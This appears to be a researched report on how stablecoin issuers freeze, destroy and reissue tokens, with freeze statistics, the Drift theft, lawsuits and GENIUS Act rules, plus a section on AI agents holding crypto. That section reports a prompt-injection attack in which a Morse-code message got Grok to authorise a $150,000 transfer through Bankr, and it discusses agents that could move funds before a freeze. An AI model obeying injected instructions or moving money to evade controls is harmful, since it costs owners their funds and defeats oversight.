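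As of 2026, *Truth Terminal*, an entry in The Grid's directory of crypto projects, lists the bot as active and still calls it "semi-autonomous". The $43 million figure from January 2025 is not a reliable estimate of what the holdings are worth now, since memecoins can lose most of their value in weeks. Anyone can look up the balances at the bot's published address, but the foundation can also keep assets at other addresses, so a reliable total would have to come from the foundation's own financial records.

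### Money that arrives unasked

Once Truth Terminal had posted its wallet address, anyone could send it tokens without asking Ayrey, a bank or a government. Donors needed only the address and enough of Solana's currency to pay the network fee. A bank can return a suspicious deposit, but Ayrey had no practical way to refuse the tokens, because the recipient of a transfer doesn't have to sign anything or be online.

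Many of the donors sent tokens to publicize them. Suppose someone creates a billion units of a new memecoin at almost no cost, keeps most of them and sends the bot 20 million. Traders who look up the bot's address see the coin's name. If the bot then mentions the coin, or if people expect it to, the price goes up and the creator can sell. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard. By late October 2024 it held more than 300 tokens, most of them worthless.

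This weakens the more alarming reading of the episode. A widely shared post on X described an AI that had escaped human plans, spread a meme "like a memetic supervirus" and was about to become a millionaire. The bot may have charmed some donors, but a large share of the gifts came from people who were using it, not people it had talked out of their savings. The tokens they gave away had cost them almost nothing.

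A program with a large audience can attract money from people who hope to profit from its attention. These donors may be anonymous and in any country, so a government could not realistically find and forbid them all, whatever their motives. Blocking incoming money is therefore nearly hopeless for assets that no company controls, and keeping money from an AI agent depends on whether anyone can stop it from going out again. Gifts also complicate investigations, because a large balance at an address is no evidence that its owner asked for the money or even knew about it.

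### Two wallets without a person in the way

Unlike Truth Terminal, the trading agent Lobstar Wilde could make payments itself. SolanaFloor reports that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it with the agent framework OpenClaw, connected it to trading services and gave it a Solana wallet. On 20 February 2026, Pash announced that the wallet held $50,000 and that he had told the agent to make no mistakes. The goal was to turn the money into $1 million.

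On 22 February an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, a small sum in Solana's currency, for his uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent him about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, its entire holding of a memecoin associated with it, worth $441,788 at the time. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) traces the error to a crash that wiped the agent's record of its balance but not its wallet files, so that after restarting it mistook everything it owned for a small recent purchase. Observers cited in Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) suspected a decimal or interface error instead. In either case, there seems to have been no check comparing the amount with the request after the model made its decision and before the transaction was signed.

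Pash could have prevented this payment by keeping the key and approving large transfers himself, or by putting the tokens in a smart contract with a daily limit. Telling a model to make no mistakes doesn't restrict what it can transfer. After the network had accepted the payment, only the recipient could return the tokens, and he sold some of them for about $40,000.

Grok, xAI's chatbot, lost money under a different arrangement. Bankr, a crypto service that takes instructions from posts on X, had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's X account alone controlled it. Grok did not need a key because Bankr's software treated Grok's posts as orders.

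In May 2026 an attacker sent a Grok-linked wallet an unsolicited token that unlocked Bankr's transfer tools for it, then used a message in Morse code to get Grok to authorise a payment. Bankr's bot sent 3 billion units of a token called DRB, worth between $150,000 and $200,000 according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

Bankr was best placed to refuse this payment. Its software carried out the transfer, and it could have required a second confirmation or declined to take payment orders from a chatbot that replies to strangers. xAI could have prevented Grok from posting such orders, but it did not help run the wallet. About 80 percent of the money later came back to Bankr, and the rest is in dispute.

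Tether and Circle could not have blocked any of these gifts or losses, because none of them was in USDT or USDC. For Truth Terminal, this limit would not have mattered much. Ayrey operated under his own name, could shut the bot down whenever he liked, and controlled the bitcoin and all the memecoins. A court order to him, or later to the foundation, would have stopped all the spending, though gifts would have kept arriving. The same order to Pash would have worked only if it had reached him before his agent signed the transaction.

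## How does a stablecoin issuer freeze an address, and how often is it too late?

A stablecoin issuer freezes an address by changing one entry in the token's smart contract. The USDT contract on Ethereum, whose source code Alchemy reproduces on its site for blockchain developers, stores a yes-or-no mark for each address. The function addBlackList sets the mark to yes, and removeBlackList sets it back to no. Before each transfer, the contract checks the mark of the address the USDT would come from and rejects the transfer if the mark is yes.

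Only the contract's owner can call these functions. The owner is itself an address, and several people at Tether must sign before it can act. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an audit of every USDT freeze on Ethereum and Tron up to 12 August 2026, describes the power as resting on a single key. That description fits the token contract, which accepts any instruction from the owner's address, but it leaves out the multiple signers behind that address. A court can change the list only through Tether. The contract publishes every change, so outsiders can count freezes exactly, but Tether doesn't give its reasons for each one.

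In Circle's USDC contract, a separate role called the blacklister can freeze an address with one transaction. The contract blocks a transfer if either the sender or the recipient is on the list, while the USDT contract checks only the sender, so people can still send USDT to a frozen address. Bitquery found that 2,912 addresses had received a total of $918 million after Tether froze them. The transfers succeeded, and the payers' wallets reported them as successful, but the recipients could not spend the money. An agent that sells summaries for USDT might therefore keep making sales after a freeze, though it could not spend the proceeds.

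### What a freeze leaves alone

A freeze leaves the holder with the private key, any other assets at the address and any other addresses, as it did for the agent whose 96 USDC Circle froze. If an address holds both USDT and USDC, Tether and Circle must each decide to freeze their own token to stop both. BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* warns companies about freezes because many of them protect their keys against theft and assume they can't lose access to their money any other way. BlockSec is a blockchain security company that sells address-screening software, so it has an interest in the warning.

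Tether keeps a separate list of frozen addresses for each blockchain. According to BlockSec's *USDT Blacklist 2026* (2026), freezing an address on Tron does not freeze the holder's USDT on Ethereum, though Tether tends to apply the same reasoning to both addresses when it knows that one party is behind them.

The frozen tokens still exist. They count towards the total supply, and Tether can release them by clearing the mark.

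### Destroying and replacing tokens

Tether can also delete a frozen balance with a third function, destroyBlackFunds, which checks that the address is on the blacklist, sets its balance to zero and subtracts the same amount from the total supply. The function cannot send the money to anyone else. To repay a victim, Tether has to create new tokens, which always go to the contract owner's address, and then send them to the victim in an ordinary transfer.

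Suppose a thief's address holds 50,000 USDT and a court awards the money to the police. Tether destroys the 50,000, which leaves the thief with the key to an empty address. Tether then issues another 50,000 to itself and sends them to an address that the police control. None of these steps requires the thief's signature, and the total supply of USDT doesn't change.

Destroying frozen tokens takes far longer than freezing them. BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026) reports that a freeze takes minutes to hours after an official request, while destruction in a civil forfeiture case takes six to eighteen months. A court usually has to rule first, and Tether repeats the tracing work because it could be liable for destroying an innocent person's tokens. On 18 June 2025, Tether destroyed just under $196 million in tokens at eight addresses in 24 seconds, the largest destruction in a single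 day. The largest of the eight addresses held $87.5 million that Tether had frozen in November 2023.

Destroying a token cancels the holder's claim but leaves the reserve with the issuer. Whether anyone is repaid depends on whether the issuer then reissues the tokens. Tether told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that it had reissued $1.1 billion in tokens obtained through crime (*Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*). Bitquery counts $1.43 billion destroyed in all. If both figures are right, Tether has replaced most of what it destroyed, but only Tether can match particular destroyed tokens to particular victims.

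Circle says it cannot invalidate frozen USDC and issue replacements. In August 2025 a Wisconsin court ordered it to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a local man, and Circle did so at once. In December a judge ordered it to invalidate those tokens and send the same number of new ones to the sheriff. Circle replied that it could not, and state prosecutors filed a criminal complaint accusing it of disobeying the court.

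Circle's documentation supports its description of the contract, in which an entity that creates tokens can destroy only those at its own address. But Circle can replace the contract's code, as a tracing expert told ICIJ, so it could give itself the power to destroy tokens at other addresses. In a footnote to its court filing, Circle also disclosed a general agreement with federal prosecutors to freeze some stolen USDC permanently and compensate the victims. If Circle compensates them with new tokens, the result is much the same as destroying the stolen tokens and reissuing them.

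### How much the issuers have frozen

BlockSec counted 4,163 addresses that Tether froze on Ethereum and Tron during 2025, holding $1.26 billion. Bitquery separately counted 4,166 freezes that year, and the difference of three matches the three addresses that BlockSec found on the list more than once. The number of freezes is therefore more reliable than most figures in this field.

| Period | Addresses frozen | Value when frozen | Source |
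|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,163 | $1.26 billion | BlockSec |
| January to June 2026 | about 2,463 | about $1.66 billion | BlockSec |
| November 2017 to 12 August 2026 | 11,045 | $5.85 billion | Bitquery |

The last row includes money that is no longer frozen. Subtracting the $1.43 billion that Tether destroyed and the roughly $750 million at addresses it later unfroze leaves about $3.7 billion still frozen.

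Tether destroyed $698 million in tokens in 2025, equal to 55.6 percent of the value it froze that year. Some of those tokens had been frozen in 2023 and 2024, so the share of the value frozen in 2025 that was destroyed by the end of that year is smaller.

Tether took 383 addresses off the list during 2025, including some it had added in earlier years. Only 150 of those were among the 4,163 it had added in 2025, which gives the removal rate of 3.6 percent. That rate is low partly because it counts only removals by 31 December, so an address frozen in December had at most a month to get off the list. Bitquery found that, over the list's whole history, Tether had released 1,303 of 11,045 addresses, or about 12 percent. The median wait for release was 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. Labelling services had flagged only four of the released addresses as illicit, so Bitquery regards these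 freezes as mistakes. That seems likely for many of them, though labels are scarce even among addresses that are still frozen.

A few large balances account for most of the frozen money. In 2025, 275 addresses held three quarters of the frozen value, while 1,404 held nothing. DailyCoin's *Inside Tether's Freeze Machine* found that one batch on 12 July 2025 covered 796 addresses, nearly a fifth of the year's total, but only $1.99 million. On 23 April 2026, Tether froze $344 million at two Tron addresses, which the US Treasury's sanctions office identified as property of Iran's central bank. Another $131 million linked to Iran followed on 14 July.

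Tether and Circle froze far more after the hack of the Binance exchange in late October 2026 than was frozen in April. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the two issuers froze between $2.3 billion and $2.4 billion, almost twice what Tether froze in all of 2025. Some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers.

Circle usually freezes much less than Tether. From 2023 to 2025, Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, while Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses, according to BlockSec. The gap may be narrowing, because Circle's blacklist appears to have more than doubled in a year. Wu and colleagues found 341 blacklisted USDC addresses on Ethereum up to August 2025, and Bitquery counted 808 a year later, though the two counts may not be comparable. Circle has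 reversed 27.6 percent of its freezes on Ethereum, compared with 11.3 percent for Tether.

### Why a freeze arrives late

Before an issuer can freeze an address, a victim has to report a theft or an investigator has to trace the money through several transfers to the address that now holds it. Finding the address is usually the slowest part of the process. In 2026, only about a fifth of freezes came within a week of the address's first deposit, according to Bitquery. Tether has frozen all 180 addresses on the American sanctions list, so Bitquery attributes delays in other cases to slow detection rather than reluctance to freeze.

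An official then has to write a request or ask a judge for an order, and somebody at the issuer has to check it. A detective told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle either declined a police request or received a court order after the money had left. The people involved also take days off, while a program can move money at any hour of the week. Tether's freezes in 2025 totalled between 535 and 786 addresses for each day of the working week, but only 86 for Sundays. Saturdays had the highest total, 932, but 796 of those addresses were frozen on 12 July, leaving 136 for all the other Saturdays of the year. The Saturday total is therefore weak evidence for BlockSec's suggestion that Tether might be working through the week's requests in batches.

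The third delay comes from Tether's safeguard against misuse. One signer proposes a freeze, and it takes effect only after enough others have confirmed it. Until then, the holder can still spend. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* reported that more than $78 million had moved during such gaps on Tron and Ethereum, and gave an example of a 44-minute gap. Wu and colleagues found 116 sizeable withdrawals during the gaps on Ethereum, worth $73.7 million. The median gap in those cases was 5.3 hours, which probably overstates the usual wait because a longer gap gives the holder more time to withdraw. Circle avoids this delay because one signature from its blacklister is enough.

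A freeze is a transaction, so it has no effect until a validator puts it in a block. When Tether froze five Ethereum addresses holding 24.35 million USDT on 9 November 2026, all five entries appeared in the same block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). But eight of Tether's attempts between October 2021 and February 2024 failed because Tether had not allowed enough computation for them. In another case that Wu and colleagues reconstructed, Tether submitted a freeze with a fixed fee of 50 gwei per unit of computation. The network's minimum price rose above that, so the freeze waited for more than three hours. Twenty-two minutes after Tether submitted the freeze, the target submitted a transfer of 100,000 USDT, which went through within ten seconds.

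### How often the money has already gone

*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, the paper by Wu and colleagues, has the most careful measurement. They collected every blacklisting of an Ethereum address in the USDT and USDC contracts from November 2017 to August 2025, which gave them 2,418 USDT addresses and 341 USDC addresses. They then removed four groups:

- addresses that the issuer had later released
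- addresses that Tether had frozen only to recover tokens sent there by mistake
- shared services, such as mixers and the deposit accounts of exchanges
- addresses that had never held the stablecoin

This left 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses whose holders had something to lose and might have tried to save it.

When the freeze took effect, 146 of the USDT addresses (7.3 percent) and 23 of the USDC addresses (18.7 percent) were empty. Another 250 USDT addresses and 7 USDC addresses held less than $1,000. The freezes still locked $1.41 billion in USDT and $108 million in USDC.

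The paper calls its results lower bounds, and they do miss holders who move $5 million and leave $5 behind. But they may also include owners who emptied their addresses through ordinary spending months earlier. The percentages count addresses, not dollars. The USDC figure rests on 23 cases, too few to conclude that Circle is more than twice as likely as Tether to be late. The sample also excludes Tron, where Tether made 84 percent of its freezes in 2025.

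Freezes probably come too late more often on Tron than on Ethereum. In Bitquery's data, about 12 percent of frozen addresses on Ethereum and 22 percent on Tron had no balance. BlockSec's figure for both blockchains in 2025 is 33.7 percent. Neither company applied the filters that Wu and colleagues used, so some of these addresses may never have held any USDT. Tether may also freeze an empty address to stop a criminal network from using it again.

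To find out when the money left, Wu and colleagues grouped each address's outgoing transfers into bursts of activity and kept the bursts that moved at least $1,000 and at least a tenth of the available money. Only nine ended within about four minutes of the freeze, and they moved $25.7 million in total, with a median of $3.8 million. Bursts between four minutes and about a day before the freeze moved $181 million, and those between a day and 88 days before it moved $1.63 billion. Some of this was surely ordinary spending, but the ledger doesn't show why money was moved. Even so, the race between a freeze and a transfer to get into the next block, which is the paper's headline subject, explains very little of the loss, because most of the money left before anyone was trying to freeze it.

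Bitquery compared fast freezes with slow ones. The table shows what share of all the money an address had received was gone when Tether froze it.

| Time from first deposit to freeze | Gone, Ethereum | Gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery's data don't fully support its conclusion that Tether's success depends almost entirely on its speed, because Bitquery measures time from the first deposit, not from the first sign of crime. A shop that receives $10,000 a month and always spends the previous month's takings will have taken in $60,000 after six months and have $10,000 left. The other 83 percent would count as "gone", even though the shop spent it in the ordinary course of business. Ordinary spending alone therefore tends to raise the percentage for older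 addresses. The first row is stronger evidence, since a week leaves less time for such spending, and even there two fifths of the money on Ethereum and nearly three quarters on Tron had left before Tether froze it.

The same audit found, however, that at least half of the frozen addresses on Ethereum still held everything they had received. Of the money that left addresses Tether froze quickly, $629 million went to other addresses that Tether later froze, 2.4 times as much as went to all the exchanges Bitquery could identify. When Tether freezes one address too late, it may therefore still be able to freeze the money at another, as long as the money stays in USDT and somebody keeps following it.

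### What would happen if both sides bid

The nine last-minute cases matter more for the future than for the past. Wu and colleagues modeled them as a contest in which an issuer and a holder each offer a payment to have their own transaction processed first. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined offers, so an issuer that offers $3 against the holder's $1 wins 75% of the time. The holder wants to keep the money, and the issuer wants to avoid a penalty. The model sets that penalty at no less than twice the sum at stake because American sanctions law allows fines of that size. The issuer pays its offer even if it loses, while the holder pays only after winning.

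In this version of the model, if the address holds $1 million and the penalty is $2 million, the issuer offers about $489,000, the holder offers about $364,000, and the issuer wins 57 percent of the time. If the penalty is $20 million, the issuer wins 85 percent of the time but offers about $2.6 million, more than twice the amount it is trying to freeze.

The model leads to three conclusions. An issuer that faces heavy penalties cannot refuse to bid, since the holder would then win for almost nothing. Bidding has fixed costs that small holders cannot afford by themselves, so the issuer would end up facing a few specialists. Harsher penalties make freezes more reliable, but they also raise payments to the people who order transactions, with no upper limit. At some point it would be cheaper for an issuer to gain control over that ordering than to keep paying for it. Wu and colleagues consider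 this a threat to the blockchain's neutrality, because a government could then influence which transactions go first by pressuring a stablecoin company.

Actual fees are far below these amounts. Whale Alert (2026) recorded a freeze of 175 million USDT at one Ethereum address on 29 October 2026. The fee was 0.034 ether, or about $57 at the late-November price. Presumably nobody was bidding against Tether. But the study found that Tether's fees, after years at or below the typical level, rose sharply from the second half of 2023, so the company seems to have learned that a freeze with a low fee can arrive late. The model is best read as describing what contests would cost if they became common. They were very rare over almost eight years.

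### Hours against seconds

An agent with sole use of its key can sign a transfer in a fraction of a second. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) notes that stablecoin transfers often become final within seconds. In April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from the trading platform Drift in 12 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *Circle CEO Addresses Lack of Stablecoin Freezes During Crypto Thefts* (2026).

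An issuer needs at least several minutes to freeze an address. It took hours after the Binance hack, when the whole industry was watching, and usually more than a week passes between the first deposit and the freeze. At ten seconds per transfer, an agent could make 360 consecutive transfers in an hour. If it were ready to move its money at the first sign of trouble, it would almost always do so before an issuer that started at the same moment could freeze the address.

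Most holders don't get that moment of warning, or don't use it. The issuer gives no notice, and the median Ethereum result suggests that people commonly leave their money in place until the freeze. A program with no reason to expect a freeze would do the same. Speed helps an agent only if it, or the person behind it, is watching for signs of a freeze and has decided in advance to move the money. Even if the money moves in time, Tether or Circle can freeze the new address, though for USDT that takes another round of signatures.

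An agent's small balance may protect it from a freeze better than its speed does. Excluding empty addresses, the median balance that Tether froze was $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron. The median x402 seller in Coinbase's catalogue had earned $3.96 in its lifetime. Tether does freeze small balances, as it did in the July batch, but that batch covered hundreds of addresses at once. A lone agent with a few hundred dollars might keep its money because tracing it would not be worth an investigator's time.

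## When do Tether and Circle agree to freeze?

Once an investigator has traced money to an address, Tether or Circle still has to agree to freeze it. Tether often agrees when a police officer asks, but Circle usually wants a court order first.

### What each company promises

Tether's terms allow it to freeze USDT where the law requires a freeze or where Tether "deems it prudent", according to BlockSec. That wording covers almost anything, so a holder who objects has little in the contract to rely on. Most freezes start with a request from the police. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026), a guide by the law firm EMM Legal for people whose tokens Tether has frozen, reports that more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries work with Tether. The agencies often request a freeze before they have begun formal proceedings. Tether verifies the request but, as BlockSec notes, does not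 always insist on a court order. It also freezes some addresses without a request, after software has linked them to crime.

Tether has changed how it uses this discretion. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned addresses belonging to the mixer Tornado Cash, and Tether declined to freeze them unless law enforcement told it to. It said it was in almost daily contact with police and responded quickly. In December 2023, it announced in a blog post that it would freeze sanctioned addresses voluntarily, and it soon blocked 161 wallets, according to Blockworks' *16 months later, Tether finally bends to OFAC* (2023). Because the policy is voluntary, Tether could presumably reverse it.

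Circle, by contrast, has a policy of not blocking addresses, with two exceptions. It may block an address if it decides that not doing so would threaten the security or reliability of the USDC network, for example after someone steals a key that can create tokens. It will also block an address to comply with a law or an order from a court or government authority that has jurisdiction over Circle. It lifts a block after the authority formally confirms that the order no longer applies.

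Circle's *USDC Terms*, its contract with holders, let it block any address that it determines, "in its sole discretion", may be associated with illegal activity. Another clause ties blocking to the narrower policy, so a lawyer could argue about which clause governs. So when Circle says that it freezes only under legal compulsion, it is describing how it has chosen to act, and the contract arguably lets it do more. The terms also free Circle from any duty to work out where a holder's USDC came from.

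### The Drift theft

The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, publicly tested Circle's policy. In late 2025, people posing as a trading firm approached Drift's staff at a conference and gradually won their trust (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). By 30 March 2026, they had tricked members of Drift's security council into signing transactions that could be submitted later. On 1 April, they used these transactions to take over the platform, created a worthless token, inflated its price and borrowed real assets against it. They took about $285 million in 12 minutes. Investigators later attributed the theft to North Korea.

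Moving the stolen USDC took much longer, with estimates ranging from six to eight hours. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (2026) reports that the thieves moved more than $230 million in USDC from Solana to Ethereum in over 100 transactions. They used Circle's Cross-Chain Transfer Protocol, which destroys USDC on one blockchain and creates the same amount on another. On Ethereum they exchanged the USDC for ether, which nobody can freeze. Security researchers found that the stolen USDC had sat in the thieves' wallets for one to three hours before crossing, during business hours in New York, where Circle has its headquarters. People began alerting Circle on social media within an hour of the theft.

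When a freeze comes late, it is usually because nobody has found the money yet. In this case people were watching the money move, and Circle had enough time to freeze it, since that takes only one signature, but it had no order to do so.

Other, smaller firms did freeze some of the stolen money. DL News' *Drift degen sues Circle, alleging stablecoin giant ‘did nothing’ during $295m hack* (2026) reports that the thieves got away with only $230 million of the $295 million total loss because of those freezes.

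Circle probably could not have saved the whole $230 million. After the first freeze, the thieves would have swapped the rest for another asset, though selling that much quickly might have cost them a lot. CryptoSlate notes that they avoided USDT and suggests they were betting that Circle would not use its blacklist. If Circle had a reputation for quick freezes, the thieves might never have held so much USDC.

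ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, responded with a list of 15 cases since 2022 in which he alleges that Circle did too little about a total of more than $420 million in illicit funds. Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, told a press conference in Seoul that the company can freeze a wallet "at the direction of law enforcement or the courts", Gizmodo reported. He argued that a private company that froze money at its own discretion would face a "moral quandary".

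Circle gave a fuller answer on 10 April in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), which Okoth's *Circle Explains Why It Didn’t Freeze Stolen USDC* (2026) attributes to Dante Disparte, the company's chief strategy officer. Disparte wrote that Circle freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority compels it to through lawful process, and that this protects every holder from arbitrary interference. He accepted that the tools for faster action exist, but argued that the laws to authorise it "do not yet fully exist". He wanted a safe harbor, a rule protecting companies from liability when they act quickly against crime. He also suggested that trading platforms build in automatic halts, as stock exchanges do.

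The USDC Terms let Circle block suspected criminals at its own discretion, a clause Disparte did not mention. So on 1 April Circle probably lacked protection from lawsuits more than permission to act. Gabriel Shapiro, a crypto lawyer, wrote that he would have given Circle the same advice if he were its lawyer.

In mid-April Joshua McCollum, a Missouri resident with $23,500 of cryptocurrency in Drift, filed a class action against Circle in federal court in Massachusetts. He accuses the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the thieves, and argues that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, required it to monitor its transfer system for suspicious activity. No court had ruled on these claims when DL News reported the filing. The parties will probably dispute whether Circle owed Drift's users anything, since under Circle's terms people who hold USDC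 without a Circle account are not its customers.

The day after McCollum sued, Tether offered Drift $127.5 million in loans and grants to help repay its users, and unnamed partners added $20 million. In return, Drift agreed to settle trades in USDT instead of USDC when it reopened. Tether gained a platform with more than 128,000 users and much praise that compared it favorably with Circle. The supply of each stablecoin on Solana barely changed the next day.

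### Businesses caught in a freeze

Circle has also been criticized for freezing wallets. On 23 March, nine days before the Drift theft, it froze 16 hot wallets, which businesses keep online to pay customers immediately. Their owners included exchanges, casinos and payment processors. The freeze came from a sealed civil lawsuit in a New York federal court, so the public could not see the evidence. ZachXBT said that the businesses did not appear to be connected and called the freeze "potentially the single most incompetent" he had seen in five years.

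One of the 16 addresses belonged to a bridge between blockchains, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026). The money there belongs to the bridge's many users, so a freeze can hurt people with no part in the dispute. AMLBot concludes that a manual check would have caught the mistake, and that apparently nobody at the tracing firm, Circle or the court made one. Under its policy, Circle reserves the right to object when an order covers a platform's pooled funds and the freeze would threaten the stablecoin. The seal makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether Circle objected.

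Within days, Circle unfroze one of the wallets, which belonged to the gambling site Goated.com. In *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash*, Francis calls this unusually quick for a stablecoin issuer.

Circle followed the same policy in both episodes, though critics saw a contradiction. It had a court order in March and none in April. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) describes Circle as "slow on theft, sweeping on civil process". Under its policy, Circle can act no faster and no more carefully than the court that gives the order.

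Tether also faces lawsuits from people who say it froze their money improperly. Riverstone Consultancy, a Houston firm, sued in New York in October 2025 over $44.7 million in eight wallets. The crypto news site Yellow reports that Tether froze them that April at the request of a local police department in Bulgaria, and that Riverstone argues a treaty required the request to go through official channels. Two Thai businessmen are also suing in New York, over 42.4 million USDT at ten addresses that Tether froze within two and a half minutes on 30 October 2025. The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says* (2026) dates the seizure warrant to 19 February 2026, 112 days later. The warrant suggests that investigators had grounds for suspicion, at least by then.

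A holder can lose access to money without doing anything wrong. EMM Legal gives the example of a business that accepts USDT from a customer whose funds came from a suspect address. The holder may have to find out who requested the freeze before contesting it. BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026) reports a median wait of 18.2 days for addresses that Tether both froze and released during 2025. That figure excludes addresses still frozen at the end of the year, and the medians over the full history of Tether's list of frozen addresses are much longer.

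### Complaints from prosecutors

ICIJ reports that New York prosecutors wrote to US senators in January 2026, accusing Circle of refusing to freeze USDC at the request of police unless there was a court order. Allaire later said that Circle acts at the direction of law enforcement *or* the courts, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation unless "direction" means something more formal than a request.

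The prosecutors also said that Circle had failed to honour court orders to return stolen money, and suggested that interest was a motive. Circle earns interest on the reserve behind every USDC, including frozen ones, so it gains when frozen tokens are not redeemed. But the incentive is small, because Circle has at least 119 million USDC frozen, less than 0.2 percent of the supply. Tether has about 2 percent of its tokens frozen and still reissues stolen ones. Circle's reluctance probably has more to do with legal caution than with interest.

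Wisconsin prosecutors charged Circle with a single misdemeanour after it said it could not replace a scam victim's frozen tokens. Karen Greenway, a former FBI agent, told ICIJ that a state criminal charge against such a large financial firm is highly unusual. Circle has asked the court to dismiss the charge. It says prosecutors ignored its attempts to find another way to compensate the victim and that the Wisconsin court had no jurisdiction to issue the order. However, Circle had obeyed the county's earlier freeze order.

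### Discretion or a court order?

The case for discretion is mostly about speed. A thief can move stablecoins in seconds, and a court needs far longer to issue an order. Also, if Tether freezes the wrong address, it can release the money the next day, but if it waits and the thief converts the money into ether, no issuer can get it back. Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the crypto wallet MetaMask, argues that Tether has shown that acting early works.

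However, issuers often don't release money the next day even when they can. A company that cannot pay its suppliers for seven weeks may fail before the freeze is reversed. Issuers with discretion over freezes also face pressure to use it. Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest warned that if an issuer freezes in response to an outcry on Twitter, "anyone loud enough can trigger action". Tether at least checks that requests come from real officers, but a real officer can be mistaken or corrupt, and the governments of some of the 65 countries may want to freeze an opponent's money.

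Supporters of legal process want someone outside the company to examine the evidence and want holders to be able to appeal. Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued that if issuers go beyond what the law requires, a single executive's decision becomes the law. This objection is serious because two companies issue most of the world's stablecoins.

The March freeze shows how little protection a court order can give at first. A judge who hears only one side, in a sealed case, may know no more about an address than a Tether employee with a police request. The order's main benefit comes later, when the holder can ask the court to change it, and a court could offer that benefit without acting before the freeze.

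A short hold would give each side much of what it wants. The issuer could freeze on a verified police request, and the freeze would lapse after a few days unless a judge extended it. At Drift, this would have given Circle grounds to act while the thieves were moving the funds. It would not have prevented the March mistake, which came from a court, but it would limit similar mistakes that start with the police. Circle's policy contains no such step, and Tether doesn't publish a detailed procedure. The safe harbor that Disparte wants could make a temporary hold less risky for an issuer.

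### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, requires American issuers to be able to freeze tokens. The Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, and its sanctions office, OFAC, have proposed detailed rules. Their proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), summarises the duties. An issuer must have the technology and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that violate federal or state law. It must also be able to obey any "lawful order" and must obey those it receives.

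The Act defines a lawful order narrowly. *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a guide on a Florida defence lawyer's website, reproduces the definition, under which an order must meet these conditions:

- It is final and valid, and a court or an authorised federal agency issued it under federal law.
- It requires the issuer to seize, freeze, destroy or prevent the transfer of its stablecoins.
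- It specifies the stablecoins or accounts with "reasonable particularity".
- The law provides for review or appeal.

An email from a detective does not meet this definition, so the Act would not oblige Circle to act on one. A warrant under state law, like the one in Wisconsin, may not meet it either, although the issuer could still have to obey it for other reasons. *The Four-Month Gap* (Pratt, 2026), an analysis apparently written by an AI, reports that the Thai businessmen use the definition against Tether, alleging that it acted on an informal request from a Homeland Security agent. But a duty to obey lawful orders does not obviously bar an issuer from freezing tokens without one, and the Act was not yet in force when Tether froze theirs.

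The Treasury's proposal, dated 8 April 2026, would extend the freeze duties to tokens held by people with no account at the issuer. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), issuers would have to check identities and report suspicious activity only for their own customers, and would have no general duty to monitor transfers between other people. They would still need to be able to freeze tokens anywhere, because most stablecoin crime involves those transfers.

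Sanctions would put more pressure on Tether and Circle to freeze. The Treasury reasons that an issuer controls all its tokens through the smart contract, so it provides a prohibited service whenever a sanctioned person uses that contract. The issuer can be liable even if it did not know a sanctioned person was involved. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it is unclear how an issuer could recognise a sanctioned person at an address that appears on no list. In a case like Drift, where early signs pointed to North Korea, this liability could push an issuer to freeze tokens before confirming the thieves' identity.

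WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026) notes that issuers would have to freeze a wallet under a lawful order only if they could identify it with reasonable particularity. This may reduce their liability for failing to act on a vague order, but it is much less than the protection Circle wants for quick voluntary freezes.

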